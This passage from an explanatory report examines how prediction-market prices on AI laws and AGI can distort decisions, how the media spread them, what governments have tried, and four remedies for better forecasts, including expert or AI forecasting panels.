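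Letting such a market make the decision can also reward traders for getting a worse option chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Othman and Sandholm on certain decision markets in which even a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit this way. Traders who have bought underpriced shares tied to option A collect only if the official chooses A, so they have a reason to make A look good.

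An official who wants to know what a law would do has to ask that question directly. Specialists can estimate the effect and explain their reasoning, and comparing states that passed similar laws for different reasons may help. The specialists' estimates are harder to score than a market price because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the law.

### When published odds change the outcome

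A price can also influence the event it predicts. If a contract gives an AI bill a 9 percent chance of passing, companies may stop preparing for it and senators may turn to other work, which makes the bill less likely to pass. The same price could alarm the bill's supporters and make them work harder. Nechepurenko calls the first effect self-fulfilling and the second self-defeating, and argues that a widely quoted price becomes a focal point, a number people organise their behaviour around because they know others have seen it.

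The best evidence is from finance. In April 2024, after a report showed higher inflation than expected, the market-implied chance of a June cut in American interest rates fell from about 50 percent to 19.4 percent in a day, and traders and firms used the new figure to adjust their positions. This shows that people act on published odds, but not that the odds affected what the central bank did. In politics, Polymarket's price for Joe Biden's withdrawal rose from about 19 percent before the June 2024 debate to about 50 percent the next day. Donors and party officials could see the price, but they could also see the debate and the polls, and Nechepurenko concedes that the available data can't isolate the price's contribution.

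Evidence for the self-defeating effect is weaker still. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75 percent chance on the day of the Brexit referendum, and Remain lost. The high price may have made Remain's supporters complacent, but a side with a 75 percent chance should lose one time in four anyway.

Nechepurenko expects the influence to be greatest when a price move lasts, when many traders are behind it and when platforms agree, and expects officials, donors and journalists to respond much more than voters. This seems plausible, and it means a gap between platforms has one advantage, because people don't all follow the same number if journalists quote Polymarket at 10 percent and investors watch Kalshi at 14.

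Published odds now reach many people who never visit a platform. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT's search results in July 2026, labelled "Source: Kalshi", though only for World Cup matches and without a way to bet. The television networks CNN and CNBC made deals with Kalshi in December 2025. Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted 58 CNBC articles since then that did little more than report that a Kalshi contract existed, and found that the networks disclosed the financial relationship inconsistently. According to one headline, traders expected Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but he did not.

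Data from 2024 and 2025 showed that journalists seldom quoted Polymarket's odds after a sharp move, but these deals make that finding less reassuring. The deals also make it easier to count one price several times. An official who reads 14 percent on Kalshi, hears it on CNBC and finds it in a chatbot's answer might treat it as three pieces of evidence when it is only one.

Officials who use a contract's price to make a decision are reasoning in a circle if the contract is about that same decision. The price of a contract on whether a regulator will adopt a rule mostly reflects the regulator's own hints. A commissioner who takes a price of 80 percent as a sign of broad support for the rule is mistaking those hints for support. The price may still be a useful measure of what companies expect.

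Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts of AGI can work the same way, by attracting money and talent that speed up the technology's development. They note that this isn't always harmful. Gordon Moore's prediction about the growth of computing power, which he called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", became a shared plan for the chip industry.

### What governments have tried

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explored a Policy Analysis Market on geopolitical risks but cancelled it in 2003 amid political criticism, before it opened (*Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets*, 2025). Hanson, who worked on the project, wanted it to include conditional contracts like the one on troop moves.

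Later trials were less visible. Asterisk lists internal markets at the CIA, in the wider American intelligence community and among British government analysts, all of them small and some more successful than others. In 2007, scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Asterisk's survey of today's large public markets finds little sign of that improvement.

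The weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations that Kalshi offered in 2021 were the closest thing to a public service. They drew an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived and caused a surge in German cases, one contract priced such a surge at 3 percent. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the contracts. Metaculus, where no money is at stake, has had the same difficulty. Asterisk reports that Metaculus also tried conditional questions, but that none of the potential users adopted them.

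Asterisk argues that a policymaker choosing a regulation, or a firm choosing a supplier, would learn little from AI contracts. It criticises Kalshi's weekly leaderboard contracts for covering too short a period and relying on users' votes. This seems right for leaderboards but less convincing for laws, because Asterisk also finds 196 contracts on tariffs, with $144 million in trading, that it considers accurate and useful. That is about $735,000 per contract, roughly a hundred times what Kalshi's contract on an AI law had drawn by June 2026. AI law contracts may therefore be weak because people trade them so little, which more money could change. Asterisk's author also runs a company that competes with the markets by selling AI forecasting.

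In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasts but cautious about particular numbers. The review combines surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and contains no new data. Language models wrote most of the text, directed by four researchers who checked it. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier AGI dates a robust signal and specific dates a weak one, because separate methods all show the shift. They add that markets must define AGI narrowly enough to settle a contract, which probably makes their dates earlier than those in surveys. They also note that traders with stakes in AI companies may want to move prices in thinly traded, long-dated markets.

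The distinction between direction and level is also useful for individual contracts. If two platforms differ by a steady 5 points, neither level is certain, but a rise of 8 points on both is a clear change. For a contract on whether an event happens by a fixed deadline, a steady price is also mild evidence that the event will happen, since the price should otherwise fall as time runs out.

The review advises planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than build a plan around them as exact estimates. Governments already plan for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This approach suits a distant and vaguely defined event like AGI. For a contract that pays within months on a specific law or product release, an official can reasonably use the threshold formula if the range and the loss are honest estimates.

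### Four ways to get better numbers

An agency that expects to use AI prices often could try to improve them. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Common question wording | Contracts pay on the same event | Thin trading, waiting, separate judges |
| Subsidised liquidity | Depth and the reward for being right | Different rules, separate platforms |
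| Interest on positions | Prices of contracts lasting a year or more | Different rules, thin trading |
| A commissioned panel | Fit with the official's own question | Cost, slow updates, forecasters' shared mistakes |

Common contract wording is the cheapest option. A standards body or agency could publish a definition of "a federal AI law in force", with a source, a deadline and a list of exceptions, and invite platforms to copy it. In June 2026 Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on an AI law counted different kinds of law, so their prices could have differed even if both were accurate. But identical wording would not make the prices equal, because the platforms would still have separate judges and customers. Gebele and Matthes found the 3-cent gap in the 2024 election between nearly identical contracts. A poor definition would also affect every platform that copied it.

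A subsidy pays people to correct a price. Suppose a sponsor offers 10,000 YES shares at each of 21, 22, 23 and 24 cents in a contract where few others are selling. A trader with good reason to think the chance is 25 percent would buy all 40,000 shares for $9,000 and expect to make $1,000, or about $650 after Polymarket's fees. The sponsor puts up $31,000 and loses $1,000 on average, in effect paying for the information. The offers also make manipulation more expensive, because anyone who wants to push the price above 24 cents has to buy those shares first.

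There is little evidence on what a whole programme would cost. In notes of a 2014 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Hanson guessed that about $1 million, or $2,000 per company, would start markets on the share prices of the Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether each chief executive left within a quarter. Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in contracts that ran for at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample, so subsidies look most promising for those contracts. After what happened in 2003, an agency might prefer to let a foundation or university pay.

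Paying interest on open positions corrects only the distortion caused by locking up traders' money. Polymarket's reward doesn't cover any AI contracts, so a sponsor could fund interest on one. Paying 4 percent a year on $100,000 of open positions would cost $4,000 a year. This could remove much of the distortion in low prices for a contract on AGI by 2030, but it would do almost nothing for a contract that pays out next month.

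Of these remedies, only a commissioned panel can answer the official's exact question, including what a law would cause, or forecast extinction and other events after which no contract could pay. Its members are hard to choose. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, that skilled forecasters have the opposite problem, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting the two groups. Since skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress, a panel on what AI will be able to do should include both, and the office should record and score each member's forecasts separately.

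For a single decision, a small panel is usually the best purchase, because wording, subsidies and interest take months to affect a price. An office that needs the same estimate updated every week would do better to sponsor one well-defined contract on one platform.

Panels may soon include AI systems. An Asterisk article reports that AI forecasters from its author's company beat most human traders on a play-money market in 2024, using models that are now obsolete. It also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 estimate that AI might surpass the best human forecasters in late 2026. An official can ask such a system any question at almost no cost. The system should answer before it sees the platforms' prices, because otherwise it may partly copy them.
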